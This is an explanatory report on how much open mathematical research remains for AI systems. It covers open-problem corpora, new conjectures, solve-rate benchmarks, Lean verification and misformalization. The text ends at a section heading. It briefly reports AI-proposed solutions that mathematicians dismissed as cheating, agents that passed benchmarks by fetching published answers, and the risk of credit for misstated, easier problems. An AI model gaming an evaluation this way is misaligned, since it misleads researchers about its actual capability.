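# How Much Headroom Mathematics Offers for Automated Research

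## What headroom means, and how mathematics is classified and checked

The headroom of a research field is the worthwhile research that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do and that nobody has done yet. The amount of headroom in mathematics became a pressing question in 2026, when AI systems settled several problems on which mathematicians had published for decades. That August, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that these results had led some people to claim that AI has nearly "solved" mathematics. Whether they are right depends on how much mathematics remains to be done and what kind it is.

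Forecasters also have reason to ask about headroom, because mathematics should show early what automated research can do and how soon it runs short of worthwhile work. Mathematics needs no laboratory, clinical trial or field season, and a computer can easily check many of its results. The forecast *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* rests largely on these features. Where feedback was automatic and easy to get, as in board games and video games, a fairly small research effort has historically been enough to produce superhuman AI. Conclusions about other fields are less certain because, according to the same forecast, formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences.

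### Four quantities under one name

"Headroom" can refer to at least four quantities. One is the stock of open problems, meaning the number of precisely stated questions with no known answer. Another is the share of those problems that AI systems can solve at a given cost. The definition has to include the cost because the same attempt can count as a failure at one spending limit and a success at a slightly higher one. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set a limit of $300 on each of 68 open conjectures, and a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved one of them for $405.

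Solutions also differ in value. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved problems and sorts them into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that the number of solved problems is a poor goal in itself. In his view, a solution contributes fully only once other mathematicians have checked it, understood it and worked it into the theory of their field.

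The remaining quantity is inflow, the rate at which new problems appear. Solving a problem can also add to the stock. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who sits on the editorial board of Epoch AI's benchmark, says that every solved problem has a harder variant.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose an AI system attempts every open problem in two fields once, at $100 per attempt.

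| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems today | 1,000 | 50 |
| Problems solved | 300 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| Solutions that mathematicians care about | 3 | 4 |
| New problems each year | 20 | 30 |

Field A has twenty times Field B's stock of open problems and three times its solve rate, meaning problems solved divided by problems attempted. A company that worked on Field A could truthfully announce 300 solved open problems. But Field B yields more solutions that someone wants. If new problems resemble the old ones, this gap will widen, with Field B supplying about 2.4 valued solutions a year and Field A about one every 17 years.

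Such cases can differ in breadth, meaning how many problems there are and in how many areas, and in depth, meaning how hard and consequential the problems are. In a commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom gives a reason to expect plenty of breadth. He argues that mathematicians specialise so narrowly that they have left many gaps between the things they know, and that AI has proved very capable of making the connections that fill them. He leaves open whether AI can also break new ground. Epoch AI judged that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques.

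Known techniques can still produce results of some depth, though. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an AI system disproved the conjectured answer. Bloom notes that the counterexample added deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to the tools of combinatorics.

### Problems, conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

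An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer. A conjecture is an open problem with a proposed answer. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, still open in August 2026, is that for every whole number *n* above 2, 4/*n* is a sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*, where *x* is a positive whole number. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

No number of confirming examples can prove a statement about infinitely many cases. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That single counterexample refutes the claim that the expression always gives a prime. A proof derives a statement for every case at once from axioms and earlier theorems.

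This makes some answers much easier to check than others. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, illustrates this for Epoch AI with the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function's infinitely many nontrivial zeros all lie on a single line. One such zero off the line would refute it, and a verifier, a program that checks a proposed object, could confirm that zero. A proof would have to cover every nontrivial zero. A conjecture can also be independent of the axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof, as Adamczewski and Bloom note in a caveat to their test. Some open conjectures may therefore be impossible for any solver to settle, whatever its budget.

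The stock of open problems also doesn't contain all of mathematical research. Tao considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. This kind of work doesn't appear on any list of open problems until someone has done the hard part, so a count of problems leaves it out.

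### How mathematicians sort their subject

Any claim about breadth needs a map of the areas. The standard one is the Mathematics Subject Classification, or MSC, which two reviewing services, Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH, maintain together and revise every ten years. The current edition dates from 2020 and has three levels. Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH's *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020 (MSC2020)* gives their sizes as 63 top-level classes, 529 classes below them and 6,022 full codes. (The original announcement by Dunne and Hulek (2020), in *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020*, had 6,006 at the lowest level.)

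A code narrows the subject from left to right. In 11M26, 11 stands for number theory, 11M for the analytic theory of zeta functions and the related L-functions, and the full code for the nonreal zeros of these functions, "Riemann and other hypotheses". Each paper in the two services' databases gets exactly one primary code, for its principal contribution, and may get secondary ones. Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH's *MSC2020* (2020) gives the example of a paper that solves a graph theory problem from computer science. Its primary code falls under 05C, graph theory, and its secondary code under computer science, even if only computer scientists care about the answer.

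The number of codes overstates the number of research areas. Most of the 63 top-level classes reserve codes for textbooks, history, software and conference proceedings, and the classes themselves include mathematics education and the history of mathematics. They also include applied fields such as fluid mechanics and geophysics, where much of the work is not proving theorems. Revisions give a rough sign of how many new topics are emerging. The 2020 edition added 486 full codes and retired 113. But a topic gets a new code when it has attracted enough papers to need a label, which is little guide to how many problems it contains.

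arXiv, the free server where mathematicians post papers, usually before a journal publishes them, uses a coarser scheme. Its page *Mathematics* lists 32 categories, two of which, information theory and mathematical physics, are aliases for categories in other parts of the server. Number theory is a single category, math.NT, and so is combinatorics, math.CO. These categories are convenient for counting new papers by field, but they are too broad to show whether AI systems succeed across combinatorics or only in one part of it.

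### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person or an AI system writes the statement and then the proof, mostly using commands called tactics, which fill in the small steps. Each tactic produces a proof term, a full record of the reasoning in Lean's logic. The term then goes to the kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". The kernel accepts a theorem only if the term establishes exactly that statement from the available definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, so a faulty tactic does no harm on its own. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, and Lean's guide to validation explains how to list a theorem's axioms and confirm that only the three standard ones appear. For proofs from untrusted sources,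 which the guide says include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, a tool named Comparator builds the submission in isolation, replays the proof through the kernel and requires the theorem to match a trusted copy of the statement. Kernels can also have bugs, such as one that Lean (2026) fixed in July, and Lean (2026) points to several independently written kernels whose disagreements expose such bugs.

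Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Translating a statement or proof into a language such as Lean is called formalization, and a translation that changes the meaning is a misformalization. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a conjecture that uses this subtraction carelessly may become trivially true or trivially false. Sometimes the original wording is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set of integers, which is roughly the proportion of all integers that the set contains. Density has several definitions, and an AI agent disproved the problem's claim under one and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third. Both proofs are correct, and only a human reader can judge which one answers the question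 Erdős asked. Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new or interesting. The lack of a Lean proof does not show that an argument is wrong, since the argument may depend on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.

### Why announced successes give no solve rate

By the summer of 2026, the list of announced results was impressive. OpenAI reported the unit distance disproof in May and ten further results on 1 August. In between, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. Epoch AI considers the results up to July an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, but these results do not establish how often it can do so.

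Tao explained why in his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, the largest meeting in the field. Adamczewski and Bloom divide his explanation into four shortcomings. The most basic is that "successes are announced and failures are not". A system that solves ten problems has a solve rate of 50% if it tried 20 and 0.2% if it tried 5,000, and readers can't tell which if the announcement omits the failures.

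Similarly, a solution to a single problem is weak evidence of a system's solve rate unless the researchers disclose how many runs and how much computing it took. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Nor can a result be called autonomous, meaning free of human mathematical ideas beyond the statement of the problem, unless it is known how much people guided the search. The people running these projects are often mathematicians themselves, and when they keep their prompts private, outsiders cannot tell how much their own insight contributed.

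Tao's fourth and last item is overlap with earlier literature, or contamination. At one extreme, the solution is already in a paper that the model was trained on. Towards the other extreme, the model combines published techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls between the two.

They add a fifth shortcoming, the lack of comparison across models. Different companies announce results on different problems, so the record does not show which system is strongest, or whether last year's model could have achieved the same results.

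Their remedy is to choose the problems in advance, give every model the same budget and no human help, and report every outcome. Because the problems are open, models have no complete published solution to copy, although they may still succeed by recombining known ideas. The resulting solve rate applies only to the chosen problems. Bloom chose his problems from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty, and a random sample of the 652 would probably have been easier.

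## How many open problems there are: the OpenFrontiers count

Mathematics has no official register of open problems. Mathematicians record them in workshop notes, in the closing sections of survey articles, on prize lists and on personal web pages, and the criteria for what counts as open differ from list to list. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered as many of these lists as they could find into one corpus. Their snapshot of 10 October 2026 holds 12,151 records from 62 collections. Of these records, 11,349 (93.4%) are in mathematics, and most of the others are in physics (339) or computer science (285).

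### What the records are

Yao and colleagues registered 71 sources and wrote programs to download them and put their problems into a common format. Each record contains the problem's statement, its field, its source and its status in that source on a stated date. For some sources, including the main list in group theory, they stored only pointers to the problems, not the statements. These pointers are in a separate catalogue of 4,751 items, which is not included in the total of 12,151.

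The label "open" covers 6,162 records (50.7%) and means that the source described the problem as open on the date given. Nobody on the project checked whether that was true. Another 5,591 records (46.0%), mostly from workshop lists, are "unassessed" because their sources don't state whether the problem is still open. Most of the remaining 398 are partially solved problems.

Some "open" labels are out of date. An early version of the team's own benchmark contained 30 open problems, and a second review found that four of them had solutions from 2026. One was whether ζ(5), the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + …, is irrational. If the same share of the 6,162 "open" records were out of date, about 800 of those problems would already have solutions. The true share may well be lower, since benchmark problems tend to be famous and attract more attempts.

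The total of 12,151 also includes duplicates, which the team did not remove, so a conjecture that appears on four lists can count four times. But the total leaves problems out too, because a record may contain several questions and many lists are missing. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, for example, is not one of the 62 collections, yet *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a corpus of 2,649 open conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues drew from it. A cautious minimum for distinct open problems is 2,644, the number of open records from the largest single collection, assuming that collection has no duplicates and its problems are labeled correctly. The public lists therefore hold thousands of open problems, but the corpus can't support a more exact figure.

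Other compilers have arrived at very different totals. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench*, built in a two-day sprint, has 14,865 problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a catalogue of 3,084, some of them already solved. The totals differ partly because some compilers divide questions more finely than others. An anonymous catalogue, *Where the questions come from*, took 1,480 entries on covering designs from ConjectureBench. A covering design is a family of small sets chosen so that every group of, say, three objects from a larger collection lies inside at least one of them. The question is how few sets are enough, and a compiler who counts each choice of sizes as a separate problem can make the list as long as they like.

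### How problems get onto the main lists

Three collections supply 85% of the records in OpenFrontiers. The largest is TheoremDB, a public site that prepares problem statements for AI systems to work on. The workshop lists of the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) rank second, and ICM Conjectures ranks third. Ju, Dong and Bérczi compiled ICM Conjectures from the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians and announced it in August 2026. The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory now in its 21st edition, would rank fourth if OpenFrontiers included its statements.

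| List | Size in OpenFrontiers | Status | How a problem gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremDB | 3,909 records | 2,644 open, 1,243 unassessed | Compilers write an explicit statement and note the status its source gives |
| AIM Problem Lists | 3,470 records | 3,465 unassessed | Workshop participants propose it and an editor moderates the list |
| ICM Conjectures | 2,898 records | 2,594 open, 304 partially solved | It appears in the Congress proceedings |
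| Kourovka Notebook | 1,935 pointers | Outside the total | Group theorists propose it to the notebook's editors |

These routes select for different things. A conjecture in the Congress proceedings has at least been presented to a wide mathematical audience, while a workshop list is closer to a record of what a group of specialists would like to know. Shi (2026) wrote up one such list, *AI and Number Theory*, after a workshop in May. It opens with "big problems" that specialists generally consider out of reach of current methods, the first of which is about primes of the form *n*² + 1. Shi warns that the order within a section doesn't indicate importance or difficulty. To explain the use of its own lists, AIM noted in its announcement, *Putting math problems in proper order* (2009), that the idea that solves a problem sometimes comes from another area of mathematics, and that the connection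 may go unnoticed for a long time. If AI systems are as good at making such connections as Bloom believes, these lists may be a productive source of problems for them.

Erdős's problems account for 634 records in OpenFrontiers. Even within this one author's list, the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance", and in how much effort people have already put into them, according to Bloom, who curates the list (Adamczewski and Bloom). A record may therefore be a central conjecture or a question that nobody has seriously tried to solve.

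### Whether thin areas lack problems or lists

The records cover 44 of the 63 top-level MSC classes, and number theory and combinatorics have the most. This is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks, because only 8,011 records (65.9%) have a code, and about two-thirds of the code assignments are translations of a broad field label such as "number theory". The corpus uses 218 distinct codes, while the full classification has 6,022. It can show that number theory has many listed problems, but it shows little about how they are distributed within the field.

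Under Yao and colleagues' own field labels, number theory still has the most mathematics records, with 2,867, but geometry and topology come second with 2,371. Both rank lower under the MSC, probably because it divides them among several classes.

A field can appear to have few open problems because a list is missing from the count. The main list of group theory problems contributes nothing to the count of 12,151, yet when the same team collected 110 problems that mathematicians or AI systems had solved in 2026, 19 were in group theory, as many as in number theory. Physics may be a similar case. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 46 unresolved questions in mathematics and 36 in physics in the research literature, whereas OpenFrontiers has more than 30 mathematics records for every one in physics. The comparison is loose, because *OpenProblemBench* set out to cover both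 subjects.

Missing lists are only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took conjectures directly from new papers, so their count doesn't depend on anyone keeping a list. Combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry still supplied most of the conjectures. Partial differential equations, optimization, numerical analysis and probability each had more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry, but fewer conjectures. Researchers in those four fields evidently state fewer formal conjectures, but they may have just as many questions, since someone who wants a faster algorithm or a sharper estimate can work on it for years without writing down a conjecture. A count of open problems is probably a poor measure of headroom in these fields.

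The dates are similarly hard to interpret. Of the 3,389 records with a known year, 260 date from the 1970s, 869 from the 2010s and 878 from the 2020s so far. This rise is not a growth rate, because older problems have had longer to be solved and drop off the lists, and compilers find recent documents more easily. Mathematicians may also be posing more problems than they used to.

### A test on problems solved in 2026

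A stock of open problems counts as headroom only if AI systems can solve some of them. To test this, the same team built a benchmark of 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, and 90 that remain open. Every problem has a statement in Lean. The team wants to see whether an AI agent can rediscover a solution that appeared after its training ended.

Seven agents attempted 40 of the solved problems. Each agent had one attempt of up to three hours per problem, and succeeded only if two independent checkers accepted its Lean proof. In the "closed-book" condition, with no access to the literature or the web, each agent solved between 0 and 3 of the 40 when it could stop whenever it chose. Some stopped very early, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's median attempt lasted 0.3 minutes. When the researchers kept resuming the sessions until the time ran out, each agent solved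 between 0 and 7. GPT-6.1-sol had the best result, 7 of 40. Excluding the problems that OpenAI's models had originally solved and those whose solutions appeared before its training cutoff, it solved 4 of the remaining 15.

Live web access raised the best score to 27 of 40, mainly because agents found the answers online. Of the 181 successes with web access, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a page containing the solution.

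The closed-book results are not an estimate of the solve rate for all 12,151 records. The selection favoured important problems, which are harder than most. Of the 53 successes without live web access, 44 were on three less important problems that people had solved with short constructions. However, the test did not include the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. It also gave no credit to an agent that found a correct argument but could not write it in Lean within three hours.

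The team's searches for benchmark problems also give some idea of how fast solutions are arriving. They found 257 verified cases of problems solved in 2026, which is a minimum because they were not trying to find every solution. Of the 110 problems they kept, 34 were solved from January to June and 76 from July to September. AI systems produced the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 and 41 of the 76.

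### How many new conjectures appear each month

New problems appear much faster than that, at least if one counts every conjecture in a new paper. OpenConjecture, the dataset behind the work of Jenne and colleagues, is compiled automatically. A program scans new mathematics papers on arXiv for passages marked as conjectures, and a language model judges whether the authors are posing each one as an open problem, have just proved it, or mention it as background.

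By 21 June 2026 the program had extracted 3,738 conjectures, and the model had labelled 3,030 of them as open. Jenne and colleagues removed 769 from papers without a primary category in mathematics, many of which were updates to older papers. A stronger model then rejected 337 of the remaining 2,261, leaving 1,924.

The inflow is the number of open conjectures per paper multiplied by the number of papers per month. If the program reads every new mathematics paper, the number of papers cancels out, and it is enough to divide the conjectures by the months. Most of the papers date from after 2 February, so the period is about 4.6 months:

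1,924 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 420 conjectures a month, or about 5,000 a year.

Assuming mathematicians post between 4,000 and 6,000 papers a month on arXiv, there is one open conjecture for every 10 to 14 papers. The pace seems fairly steady. OpenConjecture's first release, in mid-March, had 890 conjectures from six weeks of papers, or about 630 a month before the later filters. The equivalent rate for the whole period to June is about 660 a month.

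The estimate rests on several assumptions, and errors in them would push it in different directions.

| Assumption | Inflow if the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| The program reads every new mathematics paper on arXiv | Higher |
| Authors mark all their open questions as conjectures | Higher |
| All 1,924 conjectures come from papers posted after 2 February | Lower |
| The models judge correctly which conjectures are open | Probably lower, since some turn out to follow easily from known results |
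| No two papers pose the same conjecture | Lower |
| The pace from February to June holds all year | Either |

At 5,000 a year, new papers would supply as many conjectures as the whole mathematical part of OpenFrontiers in a little over two years. The lists evidently miss most of them. OpenFrontiers has 878 records known to date from the 2020s, or about two months' worth. Even if the undated records were spread over the decades like the dated ones, the corpus would hold less than eight months' worth from the 2020s.

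Many of the new conjectures are easy to settle, however. Jenne and colleagues picked 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each and gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, together with the paper and web access. They gave the unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts. The median cost per conjecture was about $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71 for the three stages. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and a second instance of the same model accepted 84% of these. No expert checked the proposed results, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

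About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two stages were objects that a specialist would try first. One conjecture in combinatorics failed for the complete graph on five vertices, and one in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has a single element. In many such cases the authors had probably left out a condition they took for granted. Such a counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but leaves the intended one open. The models often suggested amendments that would rescue the written version.

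The experiment gives a rough idea of how many new conjectures are at least somewhat hard for models. The models left 75 of the 200 unresolved, and about 20 more had a proposed solution that failed the check. If all new conjectures were like this sample, between 1,900 and 2,400 a year would remain open after three attempts costing about $3 in total. The sample took one conjecture per paper, so it underrepresents papers that pose many. The share that remains open will also fall as models improve.

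The remaining problems are not necessarily important, either. Jenne and colleagues point out that nobody has seriously attempted some of the conjectures in papers. Some problems also last only months. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that used AI and recorded 717 named open problems in them, 36 of which dated from 2026 itself.

### Whether solved problems lead to new ones

The inflow might not continue at this rate if AI systems solve problems in bulk. That depends largely on whether a solution opens new questions or only closes an old one. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) provides a small case in which both happen, as the individual problems it discusses show. The "bigger problems" in its subtitle, "from problems to solutions and back to bigger problems", are mostly social ones, such as whether it is ethical to solve a large share of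 a field's problems by machine and who will do the work of understanding the results.

The OpenFrontiers count is 29 open problems, all from one area of algebraic combinatorics. A typical problem begins with an infinite family of polynomials whose coefficients appear to always be nonnegative integers. This suggests that the coefficients count something, and the task is to find out what. In one solved example, the third polynomial is 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³. Its coefficients count the staircase paths across a three-by-three grid that stay on or above the diagonal, grouped by the number of whole cells between the path and the diagonal. There are five such paths. One encloses no cells, two enclose one cell, one encloses two and one encloses three, which gives the coefficients 1, 2, 1 and 1.

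Someone who finds such a rule and tests it on the first several polynomials has solved the problem as stated, but has also created a new one, which is to prove the rule for the whole family. Even a proof may leave another problem open. For example, a two-variable version of these polynomials is symmetric, meaning that swapping the variables changes nothing. Mathematicians have proved this with algebra, but finding an explicit way to pair up the paths that would explain the symmetry has been an open problem for decades.

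Other solutions leave less to work on afterward. For three of the 29 problems, OpenAI's internal models found that a later polynomial in the family has a negative coefficient, in one case −528. A count can't be negative, so the rule that people were looking for doesn't exist. A mathematician could still ask which polynomials in the family have no negative coefficients, though this may interest fewer people than the original question.

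Problems in this small set are being solved quickly. GPT-6 Astra, given two hours per problem, produced no accepted solutions. From July 2026, OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these solutions genuine, dismiss four as cheating and are still assessing seven. Mathematicians separately published solutions to two problems, one of which is among the 10. By this informal count, 11 of the 29 problems now have answers.

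A simple model shows when problems would run out. Suppose that each solved problem leads, on average, to *r* new ones that are worthwhile and within reach of AI. If *r* is below 1, a stock of *S* problems eventually yields *S*/(1 − *r*) solutions and then runs out. Starting with 10,000 problems, *r* = 0.5 gives 20,000 solutions and *r* = 0.9 gives 100,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the supply never ends. A new problem adds to headroom only if some AI system can solve it and someone cares about the answer, so Bloom's observation that every solved problem has a harder variant is not enough to show that *r* is at least 1. No one has measured *r*, and it could well differ between fields.

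One plausible way for *r* to fall is for solutions to arrive faster than people can absorb them. If that happens, a field could exhaust its good questions for a while even though there are more to be found, because mathematicians usually find the next question by understanding the last answer. Cainelli and colleagues report that the AI-written solutions they received were poorly written and take substantial work to understand. AI systems that ask good questions would remove this limit. According to the magazine Plus, one Fields Medal lecture at the 2026 Congress ended with the prediction that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics and will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. For now, the 420 conjectures a month suggest that a general shortage of questions is some way off, though a shortage of important questions in a particular specialty is easier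 to imagine.

### Why mathematics has no ceiling in principle

Mathematics is infinite, but that alone does not settle how much room it offers for automated research. There are infinitely many theorems, since 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on are all theorems. Kurt Gödel also proved in 1931 that if a system of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. One can add that statement as a new axiom, but the theorem applies to the larger system too, so another such statement will remain.

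Some independent statements are of real interest. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. No one can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms of set theory. Settling it requires arguing for a new axiom, and a proof assistant can't check whether such an argument is convincing.

There are infinitely many theorems, but their number is a very poor measure of headroom because almost all of them are as uninteresting as 1 + 3 = 4. Epoch AI's call for problems on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown gives a more useful standard. At least two professional mathematicians must have tried to solve the problem, and a solution must merit publication in a specialty journal and be at least somewhat likely to lead to further new mathematics. There is no logical limit on how many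 problems could meet this standard, but in practice the number depends on how many questions mathematicians find time to try.

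## How much of mathematics computers can state and check: Mathlib and Formal Conjectures

Most open problems are stated only in ordinary mathematical prose. Yao and colleagues report that 1,946 of the 12,151 records in OpenFrontiers (16.0%) come with a Lean statement. AI systems can attempt the others too, but then people have to check the proofs by reading them, which can take months. How much mathematics computers can state and check therefore affects how quickly automated research can produce results that others can rely on.

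The 16% understates how many records could be formalized, because nobody has tried to formalize most of the others. When Yao and colleagues needed Lean statements for the 200 problems in their benchmark, they copied or adapted 140 existing ones and wrote the other 60 themselves. How hard it is to write a Lean statement depends mainly on whether someone has already defined the objects in the problem.

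### What Mathlib contains

Most of the existing definitions are in Mathlib. The Lean community's undated *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems by 588 contributors. Lean reports that the library has nearly two million lines of code, and Anthropic's August 2026 comparison implies about 2.2 million.

Mathlib's rate of growth is uncertain. In a November 2025 forum thread, *Evolving of Mathlib*, Zhang (2025) remembered about 130,000 theorems from earlier tests and had since heard of more than 200,000. The library may not have grown that much in six months, since the older figure may have been out of date. The dashboard *Technical Report* counts 308,129 declarations (named items of any kind) in February 2026. That is close to the community's count of 328,061 definitions and theorems, but the two counts may use different rules.

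The community's page doesn't break its totals down by MSC class, so the best evidence on coverage comes from people who have tried to use the library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in *On the ingredients for Fermat* in 2024, at the start of a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, that Mathlib covered most of a typical undergraduate degree and some material at the level of a master's or early PhD. Research usually starts well beyond that level. For example, Mathlib still lacked modular curves in August 2026, although they have been central to number theory for decades.

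The amount of required material missing from Mathlib may matter more than a theorem's field in determining how hard the theorem is to formalize. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Mathematicians wrote the target statements in Lean, and the models received an ordinary written proof and had to build any missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on how well a model could build these.

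### Why missing definitions limit research

Stating a problem in Lean requires definitions of its objects, and finishing a proof requires Lean proofs of the standard results it uses. Where Mathlib lacks these, someone has to write them first.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, that 4/*n* is always a sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*, shows how easy the first step can be. One way to state it is:

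```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ℚ for the fractions and "sorry" for the missing proof. The statement uses only the definitions of numbers, order and arithmetic, but it could still be written incorrectly. Without the ℚ, Lean would divide natural numbers and round down, so 4/5 would equal 0. The choice *x* = 2, *y* = 3, *z* = 4 would then solve the case *n* = 5, because both sides would be 0, and the conjecture would become trivial. Anyone who tries a few values can find this mistake.

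In 1974, Robin Hartshorne published a conjecture in algebraic geometry about vector bundles of rank 2, which attach a two-dimensional vector space to each point of some larger space in a consistent way. He conjectured that on complex projective space of dimension 7 or more, every such bundle splits into two bundles of rank 1. The Lean statement is about as short as the one above, but it depends on a long chain of definitions. Projective space is a scheme, an object glued together from pieces that each come from a ring. A vector bundle on a scheme is a kind of sheaf of modules, and its rank and splitting need further definitions. A mistake in any of these definitions would change the meaning of the Lean statement without changing its text, and finding the mistake may require proving theorems about vector bundles. *OEIS Open* used conjectures about integer sequences partly because they seldom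 need such chains, so the risk of misformalization is fairly low.

A simple statement can require a great deal of theory to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may have to recreate standard results that Mathlib lacks, and that this can take more work than formalizing the new argument. A system with a fixed budget can therefore find the new argument but run out of budget before it completes the formal proof.

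### What Formal Conjectures covers

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the main public collection of research problems in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The collection grew from 2,615 statements in May 2026 to 7,559 by November. Of the November statements, 1,642 are open, 2,923 are solved, and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of new definitions.

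| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 |
| Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences | 190 | 155 | 1,455 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 |
| Papers and preprints | 133 | 224 | 243 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 98 | 146 | 40 |
| Others | 108 | 178 | 286 |
| Total | 1,642 | 2,923 | 2,994 |

The collection has fewer than 1,642 distinct open problems, because contributors often formalize several variants or special cases of one problem. For example, it has 827 open statements from Erdős's problems, but Bloom's website listed only 652 of the problems as open when he chose his test set. That set included 17 problems with no statement in the collection.

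"Solved" means that mathematicians have a proof, but the proof need not be in Lean. The maintainers know of a formal proof for 1,234 of the 2,923 solved statements (42.2%). For the rest, a computer can read the statement, but nobody has recorded a proof that it can check.

Number theory accounts for 4,689 statements and combinatorics for 2,372, with some overlap because a statement can have several subject codes. Classes outside the top ten, including probability and partial differential equations, have at most 108 statements each. The maintainers attribute this imbalance to gaps in Mathlib and to their own preference for famous conjectures and Erdős's problems. The gaps seem to matter, since algebraic geometry was one of the three main sources of new conjectures in the papers that Jenne and colleagues scanned, yet it has only 180 statements here.

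Even the well-covered fields have needed new definitions. The collection includes 251 files of material that Mathlib lacked, on topics as basic as the density of a set of whole numbers, Latin squares and Ramsey numbers for hypergraphs. Contributors keep these files separate because adding a definition to Mathlib means waiting for a review and then a monthly release, and because some definitions are too specialized for a general library.

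### How misformalized statements come to light

The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. In 140 of them (48%), the formalizer misstated the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. In another 103 (35%), the formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something. For example, a definition meant for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd required the *i*-th coefficient to be odd for every *i*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient of 0 at every position above its degree, so no polynomial met the definition. Only 39 misformalizations originated in the source, usually because its author had left a condition unstated.

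Contributors catch some of these errors before a statement enters the collection. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews each submission, often with help from a language model that compares the submission to its source. Contributors also prove simple facts about any new definition. Trying to prove that some polynomial has only odd coefficients would have exposed the error above.

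Other errors show up when a program tries to solve the problem. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, regularly attempts to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection. When it succeeds on an open problem, it is usually because the problem was stated incorrectly. This method finds errors that make a problem too easy, but is much less likely to find errors that leave the problem just as hard.

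Some errors still get through. An audit of 100 solved and supporting statements from an early version found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones are the most serious for anyone counting AI successes, because a system could get credit for solving an easier problem. The sample contained no open problems. Their error rate may be higher, because a complete proof often reveals a mistake in the statement, and open problems have no known proof.

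Having a statement in place before anyone announces a solution keeps the solver from adjusting the question to fit the answer. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI also used one of the collection's statements, with minor technical changes, for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

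### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

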